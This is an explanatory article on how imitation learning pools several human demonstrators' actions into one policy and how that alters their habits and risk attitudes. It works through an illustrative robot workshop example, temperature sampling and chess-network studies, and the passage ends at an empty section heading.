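# How Imitation Learning Passes On the Habits and Risk Attitudes of Human Demonstrators

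## Background: learning to act from several people's demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by copying recorded behaviour, usually a person's. For example, someone steers a robot arm through a task a few hundred times, or drives a car with its sensors running. A learning algorithm then turns the recordings into a policy, which is a rule that maps the machine's observations to its actions. Policies are now mostly neural networks. The person is the demonstrator, and each recorded attempt is a demonstration. A demonstrator who controls a robot remotely is an operator.

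People often find it easier to show a task than to specify it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) compare demonstration with two alternatives in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Engineers can write out the right action for every situation, which soon becomes unmanageable, or they can give the robot a numerical goal to optimise, but the optimiser may then exploit flaws in the formula. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that trial and error in the real world uses up time, equipment and human effort, and that a failed attempt may damage something.

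### Copying actions and inferring goals

Behaviour cloning treats the recordings as a set of worked answers. Every step supplies a pair, the situation $x_i$ and the demonstrator's action $u_i$, and training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ until its actions lie as close as possible, on average, to the recorded ones:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(x_i),\,u_i\big)$$

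Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $N$ is the number of pairs and $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. The formula does not take into account whether an action was good. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) justifies this by assuming that the expert acts optimally, so the recorded action is the correct one. Language models get the same kind of training when developers fit them to example answers written by people.

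A cloned policy's small errors carry the machine into situations that no demonstrator recorded, where its next errors are likely to be larger. Gammelli and colleagues use the term "covariate shift" for this mismatch between the training data and the situations the machine meets in use.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the demonstrator's goal instead. It searches for a reward function, a formula that scores each action in each situation, under which the recorded behaviour would be optimal. A policy can then learn to get a high score. The textbook's example is a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. Behaviour cloning may teach it to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning may extract a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs,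 which also applies to new streets. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, one that scores everything zero makes any behaviour optimal, so it can't explain why the expert chose a particular route. Practical methods therefore need extra conditions to choose among the candidates.

### Why the recordings come from many people

Large datasets usually combine demonstrations from several people, because one person could not record enough. Textbooks tend to refer to "the expert" in the singular, though Gammelli and colleagues allow that the expert may be a mixture of several. In *AIRoA MoMa*, Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues (2026) report recording 80,809 hours of remote operation on 56 robots of one model at eight sites, which would take one person working 2,000 hours a year about forty years. The operators complete proficiency training before recording, which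 presumably narrows the differences between them. The labels listed in the paper for each recorded step identify the task, the site and the robot, but not the operator.

Smaller projects also collect demonstrations from several people. For *Robo-EMG* (2026), a dataset that pairs robot control with signals from the operator's muscles, ten operators each demonstrated each of 15 real-world tasks 30 times. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, uses 100 demonstrations per task from four operators, with the stated aim of increasing variety and reducing "operator-specific bias". Adding people reduces bias only if their peculiarities partly cancel out, which depends on the kind of peculiarity.

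Much of this demonstrating has become ordinary paid work. *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) profiles Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoid robots. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, NPR, 2026) reports on factory workers in India who are asked to wear cameras while they do their usual jobs.

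### Skill, noise, habit and risk attitude

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Imitating the Imperfect* that most methods for learning from several people's demonstrations treat the demonstrators as interchangeable or nearly perfect. But demonstrators differ in at least four ways, and these differences don't all affect training in the same way.

Skill is how well a person can do the task. Pan and colleagues quantify it as an expertise level, the probability that any given recorded action came from the best policy rather than a worse one. An operator with an expertise level of 0.9 acts as the best policy would nine times in ten.

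Noise is random variation between attempts, with no consistent direction. If an operator aims a gripper at the middle of a handle and lands up to 3 millimetres to the left or right of it, the errors average out to nearly zero over hundreds of attempts. An operator who always lands 3 millimetres to the left has a bias, which is a consistent departure from the best way of doing the task. More recordings from that operator only reinforce the error. A whole team can share a bias, for instance because the same instructor taught everyone.

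A habit is a consistent way of doing something, whether or not it is worse than the alternatives. For example, a person who consistently goes around an obstacle on the left, when the right would work equally well, has a habit but not a bias.

*Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) separates several differences between demonstrators in a simulated task, where a robot must pass a wall, grasp an object and carry it to a goal within 15 seconds. One setting adds random jitter to each demonstration's speed, path and pauses. Less skilled operators are simulated as slower and more hesitant, and each operator has a preferred side of the wall. With 270 demonstrations, replacing a single operator with six of mixed skill lowered performance by 38 to 49 points. Mixing operators who took opposite sides did not lower performance, because the robot's position showed which path it was on. The operators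 were scripts, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a human team.

That leaves risk attitude: how much average performance a person gives up to avoid, or to obtain, a wider spread of outcomes.

### Why caution is not a mistake

Most people choose a certain 45 over a coin flip between 100 and nothing, although the coin flip pays 50 on average. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* uses this case to explain risk aversion as accepting a lower average payoff in return for less variability. Researchers can pose the same kind of choice using bodily effort. Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, let participants choose between a movement of fixed effort and a risky one whose effort could be lower or higher. They then shifted the risky movement's average effort until a participant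 chose the two equally often. The difference between the two movements' average efforts at that point measures how much extra effort the participant would accept to avoid the variability or to have it.

Economists describe such attitudes with a utility function $u$, which converts an outcome into a number for its worth to the person choosing. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, tells people to pick the option with the highest average utility, $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$. The shape of the curve then fixes the attitude. Compare 50 for certain with the coin-flip for 100:

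| Shape of utility | Example | 50 for certain | Coin-flip for 100 | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave (flattens out) | $\sqrt{x}$ | 7.07 | 5 | risk-averse |
| Linear | $x$ | 50 | 50 | risk-neutral |
| Convex (steepens) | $x^2$ | 2,500 | 5,000 | risk-seeking |

Nobody in this table has miscalculated. All three people know the odds, and they disagree about what the outcomes are worth.

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that two people can agree on the value of every outcome and on the odds, yet choose differently without either being irrational. In her example, Alice needs exactly 50 dollars for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second 50 dollars as much as the first, but would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. Both prefer a certain 50 dollars to a coin-flip between 100 dollars and nothing. To explain this,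 expected utility theory has to give both a concave utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less value, and that seems wrong about Bob. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that concave utility also has trouble with small stakes. On that theory, someone who would turn down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110 at any level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any sum, however large. Defenders of the standard theory reply that people who depart from it may make plans they will not later carry out. But neither side regards a preference for the safer option as an error in itself, so a cautious choice in an operator's recordings need not be a mistake.

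Machine learning research often calls risk aversion a bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a demonstrator who is optimal apart from noise, and they list risk aversion and short-sightedness among the systematic biases of real people. Whether caution is a bias depends on whose outcomes are used to judge it.

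### A narrow gap and a detour

In an example with made-up numbers, a robot has to carry a part across a workshop. It can go through a narrow gap, which takes 10 seconds but has a 5 per cent chance of a collision that ruins the attempt and adds 100 seconds. Or it can take a detour, which always takes 20 seconds.

The return of an attempt is its total reward or, where less is better, its total cost, which here is the time taken. The return distribution describes how often each total occurs over many attempts. The gap takes 10 seconds in 95 per cent of attempts and 110 seconds in the other 5 per cent. The expected return is the average of the distribution, which for the gap is $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 110 = 15$ seconds. The detour averages 20 seconds, so a risk-neutral operator takes the gap.

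An average can be a poor guide where crashes are possible. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash in its average behaviour. Judging by the worst case alone is no better, since a car that must never crash would never leave the garage. They recommend a family of measures that covers the ground between, and the best known is conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the average outcome over the worst fraction of attempts. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) illustrates it with investments, where the 5 per cent CVaR is a portfolio's average return in the worst 5 per cent of scenarios. For a cost $Z$ and a worst fraction $\alpha$, *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (2021) gives the formula

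$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \text{VaR}_\alpha(Z) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - \text{VaR}_\alpha(Z),\,0)\big]$$

where $\text{VaR}_\alpha$, the value at risk, is the lowest cost that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of attempts exceed. For the gap that is 10 seconds at any $\alpha$ from 5 per cent up to, but not including, 100. The excess over 10 seconds averages $0.05 \times 100 = 5$ seconds, so the gap's CVaR is $10 + 5/\alpha$.

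| What the operator judges by | Gap | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all attempts | 15 s | 20 s |
| Average of the worst 50 per cent | 20 s | 20 s |
| Average of the worst 10 per cent | 60 s | 20 s |
| Average of the worst 5 per cent | 110 s | 20 s |

An operator who considers only the worst half of outcomes is indifferent between the gap and the detour, and one who considers a smaller worst fraction prefers the detour. Utility gives a similar threshold. If displeasure grows as the delay to the power 1.5, the operator narrowly prefers the gap, which has an average displeasure of 87.7 against 89.4 for the detour. If it grows as the square of the delay, the operator prefers the detour, at 400 against 700 for the gap. An operator who takes the gap every time can therefore still be mildly risk-averse.

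Demonstrations reveal attitudes to risk only when outcomes are uncertain. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that when an action's results are certain, the utility function does not affect the best choice. In a workshop without collisions, cautious and bold operators would both use the gap, so their recordings would not show the difference between them.

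An operator may take the detour because of low skill rather than caution. A clumsy operator who collides in more than 10 per cent of attempts averages over 20 seconds in the gap, so they should take the detour even if they care only about average time. The example therefore gives every operator the same 5 per cent collision rate.

Over 1,000 trips, going through the gap takes about 15,000 seconds and the detour takes 20,000, and the total for the gap is very unlikely to be far from its average. A workshop owner who cares only about total time therefore has good reason to call the detour a bias, although an operator who has to clear up after each collision has good reason to take it.

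Three operators now record demonstrations. Operator A always takes the gap, B takes it half the time and C never does. All three are competent and face the same odds. If an engineer trains one policy on all their recordings, whose attitude to risk does it learn?

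## How several people's demonstrations become one policy

The pooled policy, trained on everyone's recordings without distinguishing between operators, does not reproduce any one operator's risk attitude. In each situation, it learns an average of what the operators did, weighted by each operator's share of the recordings of that situation.

### The weighted average

Suppose a policy gives a probability to each of a few possible actions, such as taking the gap or taking the detour. The usual training loss for such a policy is cross-entropy. Every recorded step adds a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action the operator took. The penalty is zero if the policy was certain of that action, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. If the operators took action $a$ in situation $s$ a total of $n(s,a)$ times, the penalty for that situation is

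$$-\sum_a n(s,a)\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. The penalty is lowest when moving a little probability from one action to another no longer reduces it, which happens when $n(s,a)/\pi(a\mid s)$ is the same for every action. Each action's probability then equals its share of the recordings in that situation.

Those recordings come from several people. If demonstrator $i$ supplied $n_i(s)$ of them and takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_i(a\mid s)$, then with enough data the pooled policy is

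$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s),\qquad w_i(s)=\frac{n_i(s)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} n_j(s)}$$

where $k$ is the number of demonstrators and $w_i(s)$ is demonstrator $i$'s weight in situation $s$. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, derive the case in which everyone has the same weight, $1/k$. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, lets the weights vary with the situation. Both assume unlimited data and a network flexible enough to match any set of frequencies. A real network also carries over some of what it learned in one situation to similar ones, so its averages are blurrier than the formula suggests.

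In the workshop example, let A record 100 trips, B 60 and C 40. At the fork their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the pooled policy takes the gap with probability

$$0.5\times 1 + 0.3\times 0.5 + 0.2\times 0 = 0.65$$

If each operator counted equally, the figure would be 50 per cent. The extra 15 points are there because A worked more shifts, not because anyone chose them.

The weights depend on the number of recorded steps, not trips, so people who work more slowly get more weight per trip. If C approached the fork at a third of the others' speed, already steering towards the detour, C would supply three times as many steps there per trip. The weights would then be in the ratio 100 to 60 to 120, and the gap's share would fall to 46 per cent.

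### Who supplies the data inside the gap

Past the fork, each operator's share of the data changes. Of the 200 recorded trips, 130 go through the gap: 100 by A, 30 by B and none by C. So A supplies 77 per cent of the data on how fast to drive between the walls and how much room to leave, and B supplies the rest. C might have driven through at walking pace, but the policy has no example of that because C never went in. It learns how to behave in a dangerous place only from the people willing to enter it. Giving the operators equal weight wouldn't help much, because A would still supply two-thirds of the data inside the gap and C would still supply none.

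That can be an advantage. Abreu and colleagues prove that a policy pooled from two experts, $a$ and $b$, can outperform both of them only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(s)-r_b(s))\,(w_a(s)-w_b(s))\big]>0$$

where $r_a(s)$ is the average reward that expert $a$ earns in situation $s$, and the expectation runs over the situations in the test. In words, whoever is better at something has to supply more of the data on it. Abreu and colleagues give the example of lawyers, who comment on legal questions more often than other people do. They also tested the idea by training a language model on invented facts from simulated experts, each of whom knew only 1 or 10 per cent of them. With enough experts who wrote mostly about what they knew, the model answered almost every question correctly.

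The condition holds in the workshop if operators avoid the gap because they drive badly in narrow spaces. It may fail if they avoid it because they dislike risk, since reckless beginners would then supply many of the demonstrations inside the gap and skilled but cautious drivers would supply none.

### Averaging over reasons the policy cannot see

Other things besides an operator's identity may affect a demonstration without appearing in the policy's input. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of the averaging result in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. When a teacher acts on information that the learner lacks, training with cross-entropy gives the learner the teacher's average behaviour over all the cases that look the same to the learner.

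Their example has several doors, say four. The first gives 1 point but opens only with a code that the learner would have to find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two lose 2 points, and the good door changes from one attempt to the next. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it every time. The copy can't tell the three doors apart, so it takes a risk the teacher never took, opening one at random and losing two-thirds of a point on average. It never tries the code, because the teacher never needed to.

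Operator B, who takes the gap on half of all trips, may be an example of this. B might decide on a whim, or take the gap only when running late. If the robot's input doesn't include the schedule, the pooled policy learns the same 50 per cent from B either way, and takes the gap at random even if B had a reason.

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured this kind of averaging. They trained two networks to predict human moves in online chess and gave only one of them the players' clock times. People play much worse when short of time. Their moves lost an average of 60 hundredths of a pawn when time was ample, and 136 when less than 5 per cent of it remained. The network without the clock played too weakly when time was ample and too strongly when it was short. In the latter case, its moves were 14.9 hundredths of a pawn better than the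 humans', while those of the network with the clock were within 1.4.

Dziwniel and Lu then checked that the clock itself was responsible, since positions late in a game also differ on the board. In positions where players were in severe time trouble, people blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves and the network with the clock on 11.4 per cent. When the network was given the same positions with plenty of time on the clock, its rate fell to 9.0 per cent. A model can therefore recover some of the apparent variation between demonstrators, provided the data include what they were reacting to.

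### How the training loss changes what the robot does

Robots usually steer with continuous quantities rather than choosing from a list, and engineers often train them with squared error. Suppose that at the fork the gap lies 20 degrees to the right and the detour 20 degrees to the left, with a pillar in between. The policy then looks for the steering angle $u$ that minimises

$$0.65\,(u-20)^2+0.35\,(u+20)^2$$

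Minimizing squared error gives the mean steering angle. With 65% of the recordings steering 20 degrees right and 35% steering 20 degrees left, the mean is $0.65\times 20-0.35\times 20=6$ degrees to the right. That sends the robot into the pillar, where no operator ever steered. Using absolute error on the same recordings, so that a recording of 20 degrees right contributes $|u-20|$ in place of $(u-20)^2$, gives the median instead. The median is 20 degrees to the right, so the robot would take the gap on every trip.

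Some policies output a bell curve over steering angles rather than a single angle. The best-fitting curve is centred at 6 degrees, with a standard deviation of 19, so the robot's most likely action is still to hit the pillar. *Drifting Field Policy* (Koo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how robot learning has moved from such single-peaked policies towards diffusion and flow policies, which use a learned process to turn random numbers into an action. These newer policies can represent two separate peaks, with 65 per cent of the probability near the gap and 35 per cent near the detour.

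The danger is greatest at the fork. Once the robot is clearly on one side, its position shows which route it is on, as in the simulated wall task in the previous section. The recordings from that side are consistent with one another.

### How the choice of action changes the risk

A policy with the right two peaks still has to pick one. It can sample, which means drawing an action at random according to the probabilities, and then it takes the gap on 65 per cent of trips, like the recordings. It can also always take the likeliest action, and then it takes the gap every time. Between the two lies a setting called temperature, written $\tau$, which changes each probability to

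$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)=\frac{\bar\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}\bar\pi(a'\mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes, and as the temperature falls towards zero the likeliest action takes over. With the example's figures for time and collisions, the same trained network gives these results:

| How the robot chooses | Trips through the gap | Average time | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
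| Sampling, $\tau=1$ | 65% | 16.8 s | 3.3% |
| Sampling, $\tau=0.5$ | 78% | 16.1 s | 3.9% |
| Sampling, $\tau=0.25$ | 92% | 15.4 s | 4.6% |
| Always the likeliest action | 100% | 15.0 s | 5.0% |

Always taking the most likely action also means that a small change in the data can reverse the robot's behavior. If C had recorded 99 trips rather than 40, the gap would lead by 130 to 129 and the robot would always take it. With two more trips from C, the detour would lead by 131 to 130 and the robot would never enter the gap. If the robot sampled its actions instead, it would take the gap about half the time in both cases.

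In chess, this setting can change a network's playing strength by hundreds of rating points. A network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) was rated 2268 when it always played its most likely move and 1367 when it sampled moves at a temperature of 1. For scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about three-quarters of the available points. This network did not learn from human games, so its figures concern only the way moves were chosen. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), the ratings of ten versions of a network that sampled their moves spanned about 670 points, compared with about 30 in a tournament where networks played their most likely moves. The versions that concentrated their probability on fewer moves were stronger, because sampling from a broad distribution sometimes draws a bad move.

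Common tests of imitation also favour the most likely action. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual score, the share of positions in which the model's top move matches the human's, because it misses the natural variability of human choices. In the workshop, a robot that always takes the gap matches 65 per cent of the operators' recorded choices, while one that takes each route as often as the operators did matches only $0.65^2+0.35^2$, or 54.5 per cent. An engineer who chose the policy with the higher score would choose the one in which C has no influence on the route.

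### Policies that remember

The policy described so far is memoryless. A history-dependent policy also uses earlier states and actions, which can reveal who the demonstrator is. Its best prediction is still a weighted average, but each weight is now the probability that demonstrator $i$ produced that history.

Suppose each recording covered two consecutive trips by the same operator, with the operators in the same proportions as before. After a first trip through the gap, the operator is A with probability 77 per cent and B with probability 23 per cent, so the chance of taking the gap on the second trip is $0.77+0.5\times 0.23$, or about 88 per cent. After a first trip by the detour, the operator must be B or C, and the chance drops to 21 per cent. A memoryless policy would predict 65 per cent in both cases.

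In use, the history consists of the robot's own trips. If the robot samples a bold first trip, its history resembles a bold operator's recording, so the policy continues in that style. With long enough recordings and a memory that spans many trips, half of all robots running this policy would settle into driving like A, 30 per cent like B and 20 per cent like C. The fleet would still take the gap on 65 per cent of trips, but each robot's rate would match that of the operator it drives like. Clearing a robot's memory would let it settle again, perhaps into a different operator's style.

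There is some evidence that networks pick up a demonstrator's identity without labels. The chess network in *Transcendence* reads all the moves of the game so far, and when Zhang and colleagues plotted its internal states in two dimensions, the states reflected who was playing White and Black. A plot like this can't show how much the network relies on that information when choosing moves.

### Which errors average out

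Averaging two routes was harmful because both were good and the space between them was not. Where there is a single best action, averaging can help. Let $u^*$ be the best action, for example the exact middle of a handle. Demonstrator $i$'s action on attempt $j$ is then

$$u_{ij}=u^*+b+c_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $b$ is a bias that everyone shares and $c_i$ is the demonstrator's own bias, which averages zero across people. The last term, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, is noise, which averages zero across attempts. If $k$ people each make $m$ attempts, and their personal biases and noise are independent, the expected squared error of the overall average is

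$$b^2+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{km}$$

where $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ are the typical sizes of the personal biases and the noise. More attempts shrink only the last term. More people shrink the last two, and nothing in the formula shrinks the first. With an invented shared bias of 2 millimetres, personal biases of 3 and noise of 4, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is:

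| Demonstrators | Attempts each | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.63 mm |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.61 mm |
| 10 | 10 | 2.25 mm |
| 100 | 1 | 2.06 mm |

Replacing one operator with ten removes far more error than a hundredfold increase in one operator's recordings, but no team's error falls below 2 millimetres. The benefit also depends on the policy using the average. If it samples from the pooled recordings instead, its typical error is $\sqrt{2^2+3^2+4^2}$, or 5.4 millimetres, however many people contribute.

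### When a model of an expert beats the expert

Psychologists studied this effect half a century ago and called it judgmental bootstrapping. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist had rated how likely a patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the ratings from the scores. The fitting used no diagnoses, so the formula could learn only how that psychologist rated patients.

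Even so, 86 per cent of the formulas agreed with the actual diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated did. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72 per cent still did better than the psychologists they imitated.

The advantage comes from consistency. People have tired days and distracted ones, and may rate the same profile differently on different occasions. Goldberg splits a judge's accuracy $r_a$ into two parts, and the formula's accuracy $r_m$ keeps only one of them:

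$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2},\qquad r_m = G R_e$$

$G$ measures how closely the judge's weighting of the scores matches the best linear weighting, and $R_e$ measures how well that best weighting predicts the diagnoses. $R_s$ measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge's own ratings. $C$ measures the judge's valid nonlinear judgement, which no linear formula captures. On average $G$ was 0.68 and $R_e$ was 0.46, and their product is the formula's 0.31. The typical judge's $R_s$ was 0.77, which reduces the first part to about 0.24, and the judge's nonlinear judgement added only about 0.05.

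Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient. This composite had an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical formula but below the best psychologist, at 0.39. A formula fitted to the composite was slightly less accurate, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

Averaging across the 29 psychologists raised $G$ only from 0.68 to 0.72, so most of the difference between their weighting of the scores and the best weighting must have been shared. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about what a piece of information is worth, a model of their judgements will reproduce it.

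Nine years later, Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, raised a different doubt, about whether such models work because they distil an expert's skill. They mostly failed to beat formulas with arbitrary weights, which they should have done if that were the reason. On Goldberg's patients, formulas with weights that were random except for having the right sign averaged 0.30, and weighting all the scores equally gave 0.34. In a study where students predicted other students' grades, the judges averaged 0.33, the models of the judges 0.50, random weights 0.51 and equal weights 0.60.

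So a copy can outperform its teacher without capturing anything subtle about the teacher. In these studies, counting each score in the right direction, and doing so the same way every time, was enough. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which loan officers predicted bankruptcies better than their models did, with 74 per cent correct against 72. When Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, most of the officers did worse than their models.

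### Chess networks that outplay their teachers

Goldberg's formulas output one steady rating per patient. A modern network learns the whole distribution of human actions, including the bad ones, so it doesn't automatically get the benefit of that steadiness. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each expert's weight is the same in every situation, a policy that samples from the pooled distribution never earns a higher average reward than the best expert. This is because the policy's average reward is a weighted average of the experts' rewards. In the workshop, the operators average 15, 17.5 and 20 seconds per trip. Weighting those times by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives the sampling policy an average of 16.75 seconds, which is slower than operator A's 15.

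Low temperature changes this, because it turns the average into something like a majority vote. If one in ten players blunders in a given position, and their bad moves all differ, the good move is still the most likely and the policy almost always plays it. Zhang and colleagues prove that if always taking the most likely action beats the best expert, then a low enough temperature does too. They give two cases where this happens. In one, a single expert usually acts correctly but sometimes acts at random, much like Goldberg's tired clinician. In the other, each expert is reliable in one area and guesses everywhere else.

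To test this, they trained networks on human games from Lichess, a free online chess site, leaving out players above a set rating. The networks received the games only as text, without a board or the rules. When sampling at a temperature of 0.001, the network trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Neither outperformed the players it was trained on at a temperature of 1.

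Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This is consistent with weak players mostly making reasonable moves and losing through occasional blunders.

A third network, with teachers rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its teachers were too alike. A 1000-rated player may be roughly a 1500 player with added noise, but a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player by more than noise. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves in the 1500 dataset did vary less than those in the other two. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only three datasets and skill and variety changed together.

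Abreu and colleagues tested the role of independent errors more directly, again with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on all of their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. Only about 20 experts were right about a typical fact, but the other 80 held many different false beliefs, so the correct answer was still the most common. When the model sampled its answers instead, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

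Voting works here because each question has a right answer. At the workshop fork, though, sampling at a low temperature removes C's caution just as it would remove a blunder. The resulting policy follows the majority's attitude to risk more consistently than the majority did.

### Shared mistakes and personal ones

Maia, a family of chess networks that predict human moves, shows both kinds of error. Each network learned from players in one narrow rating band, and according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), none searches ahead before choosing a move. Yet each plays better than the players it learned from. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing the 1100 version to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out.

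Mistakes that many players share do not cancel out when their games are combined. Anderson and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move. The networks predict that players will keep making this move until they reach a rating of about 1500. Even when someone makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time.

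Mistakes that cancel out across a group can still be regular within one person. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) further trained a Maia network separately on the games of each of 400 players. The resulting models predicted their own player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the best group model. By checking which model best fitted a set of 100 games, the researchers correctly identified the player 98.3 per cent of the time, and 98.9 per cent of the time when they used only the player's blunders.

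Blunders can help identify who made them, which would be impossible if they were pure noise. Many of them must therefore belong to the personal bias $c_i$ rather than to the noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$.

Training a model of one person takes a lot of data if it starts from a group model. With 1,000 games, the personal models of McIlroy-Young and colleagues did worse than the group model, and became useful only at around 5,000. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced this to 20 games. All players share one network, but each player also has a short list of numbers that adjusts its predictions. They first trained the network on players with long records, then started each new player from the numbers of the most similar known player. Accuracy rose from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent, a gain comparable to the earlier method's with 5,000 games.

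More recent work tries to separate a player's style from their strength. *Matilda* (2026) adds a style adjustment to a base model that already accounts for the player's rating, so the adjustment should capture habits rather than skill. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) modelled eight elite players without using any of their games against one another, then had the models play each other. There are 40,320 ways to match the eight models to the eight players, and with one of the two main methods, the correct match brought the models' mix of openings closest to that of the real games.

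A robot policy could take the operator's identity as an input in the same way, which would keep A's driving separate from C's. This requires a record of who the operator was, but the labels listed for AIRoA MoMa don't include one.

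## Why copying actions does not reliably copy a person's attitude to risk

Suppose operator B, who takes the gap on half of all trips, does so only when running late. The robot reaches the fork either on time or 20 seconds late, each half the time, and has to finish within 30 seconds, counting the delay. If it is on time, it can take the detour and finish in 20 seconds with no risk. If it is late, the detour would bring its total to 40 seconds, so the gap is its only chance of finishing within the limit.

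A memoryless copy that can't see the delay takes the gap at random half the time. With the example's made-up figures, their runs turn out like this:

| Total time | What happened | Operator B | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | On time, gap | 0% | 23.75% |
| 20 s | On time, detour | 50% | 25% |
| 30 s | Late, gap | 47.5% | 23.75% |
| 40 s | Late, detour | 0% | 25% |
| 110 s | On time, gap, collision | 0% | 1.25% |
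| 130 s | Late, gap, collision | 2.5% | 1.25% |

B and the copy both average 27.5 seconds and collide in 2.5 per cent of runs. But B finishes within 30 seconds in 97.5 per cent of runs, and the copy in only 72.5 per cent. The copy takes risks when it has time to spare and avoids them even when doing so guarantees that it will miss the deadline.

### What standard methods match

Most imitation methods look for the memoryless policy that best matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) explain in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*. The occupancy measure $d_h(s,a)$ is the share of attempts in which the demonstrator is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Behaviour cloning matches it one step at a time. The copy starts in the same situations as the demonstrator and, in each situation, takes each action in the same proportion. It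 therefore reaches each situation at the next step as often as the demonstrator does, and the same holds for every later step.

These frequencies fix the average return. If $r_h(s,a)$ is the reward for an action at step $h$, the average total over $H$ steps is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}]=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)$$

The main reason to match the expert's frequencies is that the copy then does as well as the expert on average, even if nobody knows what the expert was trying to achieve. This works because the formula holds for any reward function.

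The spread of returns also depends on which rewards occur together in the same attempt. The occupancy measure records that half of the robots arrive late and half go through the gap, but not whether these are the same robots.

Every history-dependent policy has a memoryless counterpart with exactly the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same average return. This may be why little attention went to what a copy does lose by ignoring memory.

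### Early attempts to control the worst outcomes

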